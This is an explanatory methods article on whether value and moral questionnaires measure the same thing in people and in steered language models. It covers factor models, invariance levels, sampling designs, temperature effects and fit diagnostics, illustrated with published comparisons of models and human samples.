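# Testing whether value questionnaires measure the same thing in people and in steered language models

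## Why equal questionnaire scores need not mean equal values

A value inventory is a questionnaire that scores how much a respondent endorses each of several values or moral concerns. Psychologists wrote these inventories for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models, often after steering the models towards a chosen set of values. They compare a model's average scores with those of a human reference sample. This comparison depends on measurement invariance, which means that answers relate to the underlying value in the same way in both groups. Survey researchers have tested for invariance between countries, sexes and age groups for decades, but tests between people and language models are recent and few.

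*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared six language models with 1,282 Norwegians, who averaged 27.0 on fairness on a scale from 6 to 36. Three of the models passed an attention check, and instructing them to answer as an adult Norwegian survey respondent moved their whole moral profiles 44 to 77 per cent closer to the Norwegian average. A model steered like this could score 27.0 on fairness without valuing fairness as much as the average Norwegian does.

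A model can match the human fairness score without responding to what the items say. The fairness score is the sum of six answers from 1 to 6, and the two researchers computed each answer as an average of the six digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. A model that put half its probability on 4 and half on 5 for every item would score exactly 27.0. A model that always answered 5 would score 30, still within one standard deviation (3.8 points) of the human mean. This is a realistic concern because three of the six models failed the attention check, and their profiles still lay close to the human average on every moral concern.

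Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of personality tests in *Position*. On a five-point scale, human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so almost any low-effort way of answering gives a similar average. They conclude that similar averages are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a shared trait.

### The questionnaires and their scoring

Much of the work on values in models draws on two families of questionnaire. One comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad goals that everyone recognises but ranks differently. His classic list has ten, including security, achievement, power, benevolence (concern for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ, measures them indirectly. Respondents read a short description of a person, such as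 someone who thinks everyone in the world should be treated equally, and rate how similar they are to that person, from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). Researchers reverse the numbers so that a high score means endorsement.

The European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey, uses a version with 21 portraits. It has three items for universalism and two for each of the other nine values (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015, *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*). A later revision of the questionnaire distinguishes 19 values. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) examined this revision across countries. The usual score for a value is the mean of its items. Many researchers first subtract the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire,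 because the theory is about priorities and some people find every portrait rather like themselves.

The other family comes from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral judgement into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness form the "individualizing" cluster, and the other three form the "binding" cluster. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 scored items, six per foundation. In one half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgements, such as whether someone acted unfairly. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements. Two further items help detect inattentive respondents, since a sensible person would rate one low and the other high. The Norwegian version numbers the answers from 1 to 6 and sums them, so each foundation's score ranges from 6 to 36. The original English version starts at 0, so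 scores from different studies may need rescaling before comparison.

### Three ways to steer a model

The simplest way is to prompt the model with a text before the questions, either a persona (a description of a person the model is to answer as) or a value profile (a stated level or ranking of several values). The Norwegian persona in the opening case described an adult from a web panel who grew up in a Nordic welfare society and has a moderate moral outlook, but it did not name any of the five foundations.

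Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples that express the target values, such as essays, conversations or completed questionnaires. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the model still tends to express those values when the prompt contains no instruction to do so.

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. In the version that Andersen and Dichas used, the researcher runs the model on two contrasting sentences, such as one about loyalty and one about betrayal, averages the activations at one layer for each sentence, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction *v*. While the model processes the questionnaire, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction, α*v*, to that layer's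 output.

Every steering method produces a steered model sample, which is a set of completed questionnaires from the steered model. The changes the method makes inside the model are a separate matter, and describing them requires some notation.

### The common factor model

Psychologists link answers to values with an equation for each item *j*:

x_j = τ_j + λ_j η + ε_j

Here x_j is the answer to the item, for instance a 5 on a statement about equal treatment. The symbol η (eta) stands for the respondent's level on the factor, an unobserved variable, such as concern for fairness, that is assumed to explain why answers to several items vary together. The loading λ_j (lambda) is how much the expected answer rises when the factor rises by one unit. The intercept τ_j (tau) is the expected answer when the factor is at zero. The residual ε_j (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer,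 such as a misreading, chance, or the respondent's particular feelings about that item's topic. Residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with the factor.

Only x_j is observable, so the rest must be inferred from how answers vary together. If the equation holds and the residuals of different items are unrelated, the covariance between items *j* and *k* is λ_j λ_k times the variance of the factor, so answers to items with large loadings rise and fall together. With enough completed questionnaires, a researcher can estimate the loadings from these covariances.

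The average answer to an item is much less informative. It equals τ_j plus λ_j times the group's mean on the factor. Infinitely many combinations of those three numbers give a mean of 4.5, so averages alone cannot determine which combination is correct. The Norwegian study has this problem because it put every item to the models in a fresh conversation, which leaves no correlations between items.

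When researchers steer a model towards fairness, they hope to raise η, the underlying value. But a persona that shares vocabulary with two of the six fairness items may raise only the answers to those two, which changes τ, the item intercepts. An added activation vector may flatten all the answers, which changes λ, the item loadings. The average score can move by the same amount in all three cases.

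### What invariance means

The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh. Write *x* for the answers, η for the factor and *g* for the group. The answers are measurement invariant if

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

for every combination of values that can occur, where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words: once you know a respondent's level on the factor, learning which group the respondent belongs to tells you nothing more about how they will answer. Take a Norwegian and a model run with the same concern for fairness. Each should have the same chance of answering 6 on the first item, the same chance of answering 5, and so on through the questionnaire.

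The definition of measurement invariance does not require the two groups to have the same values. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn against this confusion, because invariance makes scores comparable whether they turn out equal or very different. A model steered to place no value on fairness could still fully satisfy the definition.

Some of Meredith's conditions are hard to apply to language models. The theory starts from a parent population for which the measurement is appropriate, then selects groups from it by attributes such as sex, age or ethnicity. People and model runs have no obvious parent population. One can pool them, and some of Meredith's theorems cover unions of separate populations, but this assumes that the questionnaire suits the pooled population, which is what is in dispute. Sühr and colleagues still apply the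 definition to language models, but leave open whether a model counts as one individual or as a population. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody takes a passed test to settle what a model is.

Meredith also cautions that, with separate groups, the condition compares answers only at factor levels that occur in both. If a model is steered to an extreme that few people reach, there is little to compare. Meredith's second caution is that invariance between two groups does not guarantee invariance between their subgroups. A questionnaire that works the same way for men and women may not do so once they are also divided by age. Similarly, a good result for one persona does not guarantee a good result for another.

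### Four levels, and what each one permits

Nobody can check a whole distribution at every level of an unobserved variable, so researchers fit the factor equation to both groups at once and test which parameters can be equal across them. This is called multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The levels of equality are cumulative, so each one includes the requirements of those before it. The right-hand column follows Leitgöb and colleagues.

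| Level | What must be the same in both groups | Comparison between groups that it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | None |
| Metric | The above, plus the loadings λ_j | Covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients between the factor and other variables |
| Scalar | The above, plus the intercepts τ_j | Factor means |
| Residual, or "strict" | The above, plus the variances of the residuals ε_j | Nothing further as regards factor means |

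Configural invariance must hold before stricter forms of invariance can be tested. If the items that measure fairness in people do not correlate with one another in the model's answers, there is no common factor whose loadings could be compared. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023) found that none of their model data acceptably fitted any of the human personality structures. They stopped there because a multi-group test would have been pointless.

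Zercher and colleagues report that earlier tests of the PVQ in the European Social Survey reached metric but not scalar invariance across most countries. With that result, a researcher can compare how strongly universalism is associated with attitudes to immigration in two countries, but cannot say which country is more universalist. Similarly, metric invariance between people and a steered model would let a researcher test whether fairness varies with a persona's politics as it does among people, but not whether the model's fairness is higher or lower than theirs. The intended claim in most steering studies is about the level, so it requires scalar invariance.

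Psychometricians disagree about whether invariance is needed at the residual level. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip this level because it has no direct bearing on factor means, but Wu, Li and Zumbo call strict invariance a necessary condition for comparing constructs. Meredith required it for fair selection of individuals, because if scores in one group contain more unexplained variation, equally qualified applicants from different groups have different chances of being selected. The laxer view seems right for comparing a model's mean with a population's mean, because residuals average to zero. It would be wrong if model runs were meant to stand in for individual respondents, because a model set to produce its most probable answer nearly every time will have far smaller residuals than people do, for reasons unrelated to values.

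### How a difference in means goes wrong

Unequal intercepts can make average scores match even when values differ. For example, training might make a model agree readily with any statement about equal treatment. Its answers to such an item would then be higher than those of people with the same concern for fairness, by the same amount at every level of the factor. The model would appear more concerned than people who are equally concerned, and if it were less concerned, the extra agreement could exactly offset the difference in the averages. Zercher and colleagues list the wish to look good and the habit of agreeing with everything as common causes of such distortions in people.

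When an item's loading is smaller in one group than in another, the same change in the factor changes that group's answers less. The error therefore depends on the group's level on the factor, and two groups with different factor means can have the same average score. Unequal loadings can also hide the effect of steering. A persona might shift the factor a long way while the score barely moves, and the researcher would conclude that the persona had failed.

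Sühr and colleagues give an example from personality testing. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loaded .60 on open-mindedness in a sample of 470 people and .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Open-mindedness thus accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers to the item and 6 per cent of the variation in the model's. These figures are only suggestive, because the model dates from 2023 and the loadings are standardised. Standardised loadings also shrink when a group varies little on the factor, which is likely when identical prompts are repeated 100 times.

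The ends of the answer scale can have a similar effect. In the Norwegian study, the model Gemma 4 averaged 33.3 on fairness without a persona, or more than 5.5 per item on a scale that stops at 6. Answers that high have almost no room to rise with the factor, so the loadings will tend to be low however the model relates to fairness.

This applies even more to raw sum scores, which most studies of models report. Zercher and colleagues cite a simulation study by the methodologist Holger Steinmetz in which differences between sum scores were trustworthy only under full invariance, when every item worked the same way in both groups.

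### Why a consistent score is not enough

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One common index, Cronbach's alpha, rises when the items of a scale vary together; for fairness in the Norwegian sample it was .64. Another approach is to repeat the test with different wording and check whether the scores change. A model can do well on either measure even if its answers are not comparable with anyone's. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model in the Norwegian study, ranked the five foundations almost identically under four different endings to the prompt (agreement of 0.963, where 1 is perfect), but it also answered "5" to most items regardless of content and failed the attention check. A high alpha can mislead in the same way. If some runs agree with every item and others disagree with every item, the fairness items will vary together because of this general tendency to agree or disagree.

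*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reworded two personality tests and found that people's scores hardly changed, with intraclass correlations between .88 and .94 (1 would mean no change), while the scores of four language models were generally less stable. If the instability is pure noise, it goes into the residuals, and averaging over enough runs still gives a usable mean. If a new wording pushes all the answers in one direction, each wording has its own intercepts, and the model might be comparable with people under one wording but not under another.

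Validity is a larger claim than either. Sühr and colleagues adopt a definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. They treat invariance as necessary for a valid comparison between populations, but it is not sufficient. A questionnaire that measured the wish to appear decent would pass every level in the table if it measured that wish equally well in people and in models.

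An invariance test can also miss a bias that affects all the items of a factor, because it detects only items that behave differently from the others. If training had raised a model's answers to all six fairness items, each in proportion to its loading, the data from those items would look exactly like those of a model with a higher level of fairness. Researchers would need evidence from outside the questionnaire to tell the two apart, such as how the model behaves in a task where fairness is at stake.

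## Building a model sample that can be tested

Factor analysis relies on differences between respondents. If every respondent had the same concern for fairness, the covariances between the fairness items would be zero, and any set of loadings would fit the data equally well. A sample of a thousand people already contains the necessary differences, but researchers who test a language model have to create them, and the method they use determines what the factor means.

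### What counts as one respondent

A sample of language models has no obvious equivalent of a person. A model could count as a single individual, so that a thousand completed questionnaires are one respondent's answers on a thousand occasions. It could count as a population, because it learned from text by countless people and its answers might reflect their variety. Or it could be one member of a population of models. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, treated each model as a population in their tests, and they note that the choice matters because researchers cannot validate an instrument on a single individual.

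If the population view is right, repeated runs of a model should differ about as much as people do. The early evidence was against this. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, ran GPT-3.5 a thousand times on the MFQ-2, a revision of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Depending on the foundation, the variance of the model's scores was 43 to 121 times smaller than the variance among people from 19 populations, even at the settings that allowed the most variability.

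GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but Abdurahman and colleagues' explanation still applies. Variation between identical runs reflects how the model spreads its probability over the answer options, so repeating a run resembles asking one participant the same question repeatedly.

Recent models also vary little between runs. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, put 15 attitude questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variance between identical runs was about 10 per cent of the variance among people. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that nine models, each tested five times in Chinese and five times in English, answered consistently enough to be identified from their answers. A model under a fixed prompt therefore looks much more like one respondent than like a population.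 To get more variation, researchers have to change the prompt or the model.

### Four sampling designs

| Design | What differs between completed questionnaires | What a factor would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated draws from one prompt | Chance in the choice of each answer | Fluctuations that affect several answers in the same run |
| Many demographic personas | The age, sex, country and so on in the prompt | The values that the model associates with kinds of people |
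| Many assigned value profiles | The stated level of each value | How closely the answers follow the stated level |
| Many different models | Training data, training methods and size | A dimension on which models differ |

Demographic personas are the most common choice, but they may produce little variation in values. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two models descriptions of American respondents, using up to eight attributes such as age, education, income and religion, and asked 31 questions from the World Values Survey. Adding the persona barely changed the answers to most questions. Both models were small (Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B), so larger ones may respond more. Even if they do, a factor in such data would describe the model's beliefs about groups. If the model gave religious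 personas high purity scores and young personas low ones, the purity items would vary together, whatever level of purity the steered model itself had.

Value profiles create far more variation. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey and included each person's answers to the 21 Schwartz items, with short labels in place of the full portraits. The information in these personas accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers to the 15 attitude questions, but only 19 per cent of the variance in the real people's answers. On whether children should learn obedience, the personas produced more variation in the model's answers than there was in total among people. Two thirds of the variation from the personas came from one line of the prompt, about following rules.

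The model gave most weight to whichever line was closest in meaning to the question, which points to a weakness in the design. If a profile includes a line saying that fairness matters greatly and an item is about acting unfairly, a strong loading may show only that the model matched similar words. The profile should therefore avoid the items' vocabulary.

The prompt should also not contain the questionnaire items themselves. A researcher who copied real people's answers into the prompt and then gave the model the same questionnaire could end up comparing the human data with a copy of itself. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by putting one person's answers on one scale in the prompt and having the model answer the items of other scales as that person. The study did this for 272 people, using each of seven scales in the prompt in turn.

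Using many different models avoids personas altogether, but the differences between models may have little to do with values. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which some statements express a trait ("I worry about things") and others its opposite ("I keep my cool"). A respondent with more of the trait should agree more with the first kind and less with the second. A respondent who simply favours high numbers will agree more with both. Across respondents, the covariance between the average answers to the two kinds of statement is therefore

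σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² is the variance of the response bias and σ_θ² the variance of the trait. In about 21,000 people the correlation was strongly negative on all five traits, between −.69 and −.82. Among the models it was positive, between .61 and .81. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models to response bias, against 9 to 16 per cent in people. A factor fitted to such data could describe little more than a preference for one end of the scale, and an inventory without reversed statements would not reveal the problem.

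Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate over 100,000 words on scales such as morality and emotional tone, and found that 17 per cent of the variance came from particular models rating particular words in their own way. But differences between models may not be the ones that a questionnaire was written to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on many subjects. A single component, which partly reflected how readily a model claims to have inner experiences, accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in the scores. Asking all the models to answer as a typical human also made them more alike, so steering every model in a sample towards the same target may remove the variation that the design relies on.

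For a claim about one steered model, assigned value profiles seem the best choice because they vary what the researcher wants to measure while keeping the model the same. The profiles should cover a range of levels that includes the target. In activation steering, the researcher can get a similar range by changing the multiple α of the steering direction. The design assumes that answers to the items depend on the value in the same way at the target as elsewhere in the range, and this should be checked separately.

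### Where the covariance comes from

The law of total covariance shows what each design contributes. For the answers x_i and x_j to two items, and a persona *p*,

Cov(x_i, x_j) = Cov(E[x_i | p], E[x_j | p]) + E[Cov(x_i, x_j | p)]

E[x_i | p] is the average answer to item *i* over many runs with the same persona. The first term is therefore the covariance between personas, which is positive if personas with higher average answers to one item also have higher average answers to the other. The second term is the covariance within a persona, which is positive if, among runs with the same persona, those with a higher answer to one item tend to have a higher answer to the other.

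If the researcher asks each item in a fresh conversation, the second term is zero, because only the persona connects the two answers and they are independent once it is fixed. One could shuffle the thousand answers to item *i* among the thousand runs without changing anything, because only the researcher's numbering pairs them with the answers to item *j*.

Suppose two personas each answer two fairness items on a scale from 1 to 6. On each item, the first persona answers 5 or 6 with equal probability, averaging 5.5, and the second answers 3 or 4 with equal probability, averaging 3.5. With equal numbers of each persona, the variance between the persona averages is 1, and the variance of the answers within each persona is 0.25. Now suppose that asking both items in one conversation makes the answers more consistent, so that a persona gives its higher answer to both items or its lower answer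 to both in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This adds a covariance of 0.15 between the two items within each persona.

| Sample | Between personas | Within personas | Total covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both personas, items asked separately | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | .80 |
| Both personas, items asked together | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 | .92 |
| First persona only, items asked separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
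| First persona only, items asked together | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | .60 |

A model steered to a single target resembles the samples with one persona. If the researcher asks each question separately, the answers have no covariance from which to estimate loadings, no matter how many runs are collected. The Norwegian study had this problem. Real data will still contain small chance correlations, and factor analysis software may fail on them or turn them into meaningless loadings.

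The last row is more misleading. If all the items of a scale correlated at .60, a one-factor model would give each a standardised loading of about .77, which would look excellent in a human sample. But every run had the same persona and the same assigned level of fairness, so the factor would reflect only the consistency of answers within each conversation.

Slight variation around a target helps very little because it produces only weak correlations between items. If two personas choose between 4 and 5, one picking 5 in 60 per cent of runs and the other in 40 per cent, their averages are 4.6 and 4.4, and two items asked separately correlate at only .04. With 1,000 completed questionnaires, the standard error of that correlation is about .03, so the estimate would be hard to distinguish from zero.

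In this formula, *p* must include everything that a run's items share. If the wording of the instructions changes from run to run and one wording raises all the answers, the items will vary together even when each is asked in a fresh conversation. That covariance belongs to the first term, although it has nothing to do with the personas' values.

### Asking items separately or together

Asking the items together lets earlier answers shape later ones. *SCBO* (2026) treats this as an advantage, since people's answers to related questions are correlated too. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) compared the two approaches on the Schwartz items of the European Social Survey. They trained one version of a model to answer each item on its own, using a respondent's background, and another to answer the items in sequence, using its earlier answers. For Qwen3.5-9B,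 in countries that were not in the training data, Cronbach's alpha differed from the human value by an average of .49 when the model answered items separately and .09 when it answered them in sequence. However, the sequential version was less accurate at reproducing the distribution of answers to individual items.

The covariance formula suggests why separate answers did so badly. People with the same background still differ in their values, and these differences affect several answers at once, so the second term is large in people when *p* is only a background. Asking the model each question separately sets that term to zero.

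Richer personas can cause the opposite error. Suchecki and Florès also asked each question in a separate call, so all the covariance in their model data came from the personas. They measured how many independent patterns the answers to the 15 questions contained, on an index that is 15 if the questions are unrelated and 1 if all the answers move together. People scored 9.7, GPT-5-mini 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.0. The models' answers were more strongly correlated than people's, probably because the same few values in the prompt influenced many of them.

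Presenting the items together can also distort answers, because a model that has just answered "4" several times may continue with "4" whatever the next item says. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models complete a 68-item survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. Within one questionnaire, the models' answers had a standard deviation of .79, compared with 1.19 for people, which fits this kind of repetition.

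Presenting all items in one conversation is closer to how the human data were collected, since people also answer a questionnaire in one sitting and may try to be consistent. But this tendency may not be equally strong in people and models. For assigned value profiles, it is better to start by asking each item separately, because any covariance between answers must then come from the prompt. A second sample with the items presented together, in a new random order for each run, would show how much covariance the shared conversation adds.

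### Temperature, averaging and token probabilities

A model assigns each possible answer *k* a score z_k, and a setting called temperature, *T*, controls how these scores become probabilities:

P(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_m exp(z_m / T)

At *T* = 1 the model draws answers with the probabilities it learned. As *T* approaches 0 it always gives the most probable answer, so the variance between identical runs disappears. Above 1 the probabilities become more even.

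Temperature affects not only the residuals but also the average answers, and with them the loadings and intercepts. The two personas in the earlier example had averages of 4.6 and 4.4. At a temperature of 0, the first always answers 5 and the second always answers 4, so the variance between them rises from 0.01 to 0.25. If they had instead picked 5 in 90 and 60 per cent of runs, both would always answer 5 at a temperature of 0, and the difference between them would disappear. Very high temperatures also make personas more alike, because they pull every average towards the middle of the scale. A model could therefore pass an invariance test at one temperature and fail it at another.

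Averaging several draws has a milder effect. The mean of *K* independent draws has the same expected value as a single draw, but only 1/*K* of the random variance. In the first row of the table above, averaging ten draws per item would leave the covariance at 1 but raise the correlation from .80 to .98. Standardised loadings would also rise, even though the relation between the items and the value had not changed, which is one reason to compare unstandardised loadings. Equal residual variances in people and models would also be partly an accident of how many draws the researcher averaged.

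Averaging over differently worded prompts removes another source of variation, as long as every persona gets the same set of wordings. Random draws may also be more informative than deterministic answers. Kriegmair and Wulff found that averages of five draws matched human word ratings better than answers at temperature 0 in all ten of their models, though the correlation improved by only .03.

When a model's answer probabilities are available, the researcher can compute the expected answer directly, as the Norwegian study did, instead of sampling answers. The average of sampled answers approaches this value as the number of runs grows. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared the two methods in the seven models with available probabilities, and the averages of 30 runs correlated at .999 with the expected answers.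 Expected answers have no sampling noise, so the remaining residuals reflect how a persona affects one item beyond its effect on the factor, such as a farmer persona's reaction to an item about nature. Taking the most probable answer, as *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* does, is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.

### Thousands of draws are not thousands of respondents

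Identical runs in fresh conversations are statistically independent, but they are all observations of the same respondent. More runs make the estimate of that respondent's average more precise but add no information about how respondents differ.

A standard formula for clustered samples shows the cost. With *n* personas, *m* runs each, and a share ρ of the variance lying between personas, the effective sample size for an average is

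nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the repeated runs of Suchecki and Florès, ρ averaged .825 across the questions. Their 1,000 personas, each run three times, gave 3,000 answers per question, but these held only as much information as about 1,130 independent answers. Even infinitely many runs per persona would raise that figure only to about 1,210. Software that treated all 3,000 rows as independent would report standard errors that are too small, which could lead to equal loadings being rejected because of noise alone.

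Contreras accounted for this in a sample of 25 models that answered every item 30 times. The factor analysis used half of the runs and weighted each row by 1/15, so that each model counted once and the effective sample size was 25. That is very small for 240 items, so the study judged the factors by whether they reappeared in the other half of the runs and when whole families of models were left out.

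A large sample also cannot correct a systematic error. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that a very large number of simulated answers can produce an estimate that looks precise but is biased. It proposes limiting the number of simulated answers based on how much they differ from real ones. Similarly, if the answers depend mainly on one line about following rules, thousands of personas that share that line add less information than their number suggests.

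### Making personas more varied

Some researchers have replaced short descriptions with interviews. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research*, interviewed 357 people, who each answered 32 open questions about topics such as their goals and important moments in their lives. They gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and Llama 3 and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The models' trait scores correlated at about .5 with the participants' own. Joon Sung Park and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result with 1,052 people, but their interviews lasted up to two hours, compared with an average of 34 minutes in the newer study.

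Interviews also changed which items varied most. Wang and colleagues compared them with personas from a chat dataset and personas made of trait adjectives, all at a temperature of 0. When GPT-4o was given interviews, the simulated respondents tended to differ most on the same items as people did (a correlation of .27 across items). For the other two methods this correlation was slightly negative, even though the trait adjectives came closest to the human amount of variation per item.

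The benefit for factor analysis was more modest. Loadings from interview-based answers were closer to the human loadings than those from adjective-based answers, but only about as close as those from the chat personas. The interview-based answers largely avoided the impossible correlations between factors (greater than 1) that appeared with the other methods. These interviews targeted personality, so a study of values would need questions about moral choices and priorities.

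Huang and colleagues instead trained a model on complete human questionnaires. Their method generates whole sets of answers and reweights them to match the expected distribution for each item. In new countries, it brought the average error in Cronbach's alpha down to .03. But such a model has learned the human covariances directly, so a human-like factor structure on those items would be weak evidence that the questionnaire measures the same thing in a model steered some other way. On value items left out of the training, the error was .08, which is harder to explain as copying.

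## Checking that the human factor structure appears in the model's answers

Once researchers have a model sample, they test for configural invariance with a series of checks. The first checks whether every item varies, and the last fits one factor model to both groups at once. Each check assumes that the earlier ones succeeded, and several published comparisons stopped at one of them.

### Answers that do not vary

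An item that gets the same answer in every run has zero variance, so its correlation with any other item is undefined and factor analysis cannot use it. Peereboom and colleagues compared 365 people in the UK with three GPT models, each run about 400 times without a persona. They used the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire on six broad personality traits, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which covers traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave constant answers to several items on both questionnaires, and on sadistic cruelty it chose "not at all like me" every time. The researchers therefore had to exclude the model from the factor analysis.

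Dropping the constant items is a poor solution if few others remain. If a model steered towards fairness always answers four of the six fairness items with a 6, the other two are unlikely to represent fairness as a whole. Assigning a wider range of value profiles is a better solution. Researchers should also look for questionnaires with the same answer to every item. Five of the 56 language models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same answer to all 300 items of a personality questionnaire.

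Unused answer options also cause a problem when researchers treat answers as ordered categories, as many do. The factor model then includes a threshold between each pair of neighbouring options, such as the point at which a respondent moves from 4 to 5, so an item with six options has five thresholds. If a steered model never answers 1 or 2, the two lowest thresholds can't be estimated from its data, and software that expects the same categories in the human and model data may stop with an error.

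Language models tend to choose some answer options rarely. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees in August 2026, the models chose the ends of the scale less often than people did and the midpoint more often. A researcher can merge rare options in both groups, which loses some of the human variation, or treat the answers as continuous numbers, which is easier to defend with six options than with three. Expected answers computed from token probabilities, such as 4.37, have no categories, so they have to be treated as continuous.

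### Whether the items have anything in common

Factor analysis makes sense only if items correlate. Bartlett's test checks whether all the correlations could be zero in the population. With a thousand runs, even trivial correlations will pass it, so the Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin index is a useful second check:

KMO = Σr² / (Σr² + Σp²)

Here r is the correlation between two items, p is the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other items, and the sums run over all pairs. If a common factor underlies the answers, the other items account for most of what any two share, so the remaining correlations are small and the index is close to 1. If items are related only in isolated pairs, the index is about .5. Peereboom and colleagues required a value above .6. On the dark-trait items, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed Bartlett's test but did not meet this threshold, so they did not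 attempt a factor analysis of those answers.

The usual estimation method also fails when the other items predict one item perfectly, because it needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, which then does not exist. This is a particular risk with value-steered samples. Suppose a researcher assigns 20 value profiles and runs the language model at a temperature of 0. The data then contain at most 20 different completed questionnaires, so the covariance matrix of the 30 scored items on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a rank of at most 19. Running each profile a hundred times does not raise that limit. The design needs more distinct profiles than items, preferably several times more.

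### Failed and impossible solutions

In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies which items belong to which factor. Software then searches for the loadings, factor correlations and residual variances that best reproduce the observed covariances. The search sometimes fails to converge, as it did for GPT-4's responses to the HEXACO-60. For GPT-3.5's responses, it converged on an impossible solution, with factor correlations above 1. A negative residual variance is another common sign of a problem.

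An estimated factor correlation can exceed 1. Suppose care items correlate with one another at .50, fairness items also correlate with one another at .50, and care items correlate with fairness items at .55. If the loadings are equal, the estimated correlation between the two factors is .55/.50, or 1.10. The items have more in common across the two foundations than within them, so the answers don't support treating care and fairness as separate factors. A factor model that merges the two may fit, but then nothing in the language model's answers corresponds to the human fairness factor.

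A factor model can fail to fit for reasons unrelated to the language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė planned an invariance check based on changes in model fit, but dropped it because their three-factor models did not converge reliably. They attribute this to short subscales and a small sample of 100 completed questionnaires per language model. The 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire could have the same problem, since it has only two items for most values. Researchers can check for this by fitting the same factor model to random human subsamples as large as the language model's sample. If those fits fail just as often, the cause is the questionnaire or the sample size.

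### Fit in each group separately

Once the factor model converges, fit indices describe how well it reproduces the data. The SRMR is roughly the typical difference between the observed correlations and those the factor model implies. The other two common indices start from χ², a measure of total misfit, and the degrees of freedom, df, which count the observed variances and covariances minus the estimated parameters:

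RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the sample size, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which all items are unrelated. Negative differences are set to zero. The CFI measures how much of the baseline's misfit the factors remove. Common thresholds for acceptable fit are a CFI of at least .95 and an RMSEA of at most .06.

Sühr and colleagues applied these thresholds in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They gave the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using 100 short personas such as a vegan who practises yoga. With one factor per trait, the fit was similarly poor for GPT-4 (a CFI of .78) and people (.79). When each trait had three narrower factors, as the questionnaire's designers intended, the human CFI rose to .90 and GPT-4's fell to .55.

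That fall is odd, because one factor is a special case of three factors that can correlate freely. Some of these solutions may have had extra restrictions or failed to converge properly. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree brought the fit for the human data close to acceptable, but the analysis with that factor did not converge for any of the language models, so the researchers did not run a multi-group test.

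The human benchmark was weak in both early studies. Peereboom and colleagues' human data had a CFI of .75 on the HEXACO-60, and Sühr and colleagues' full five-factor model of human Big Five answers had a CFI of only .71. If people do not fit the human structure well, a poor fit in a language model is weak evidence that the questionnaire measures something different in the model.

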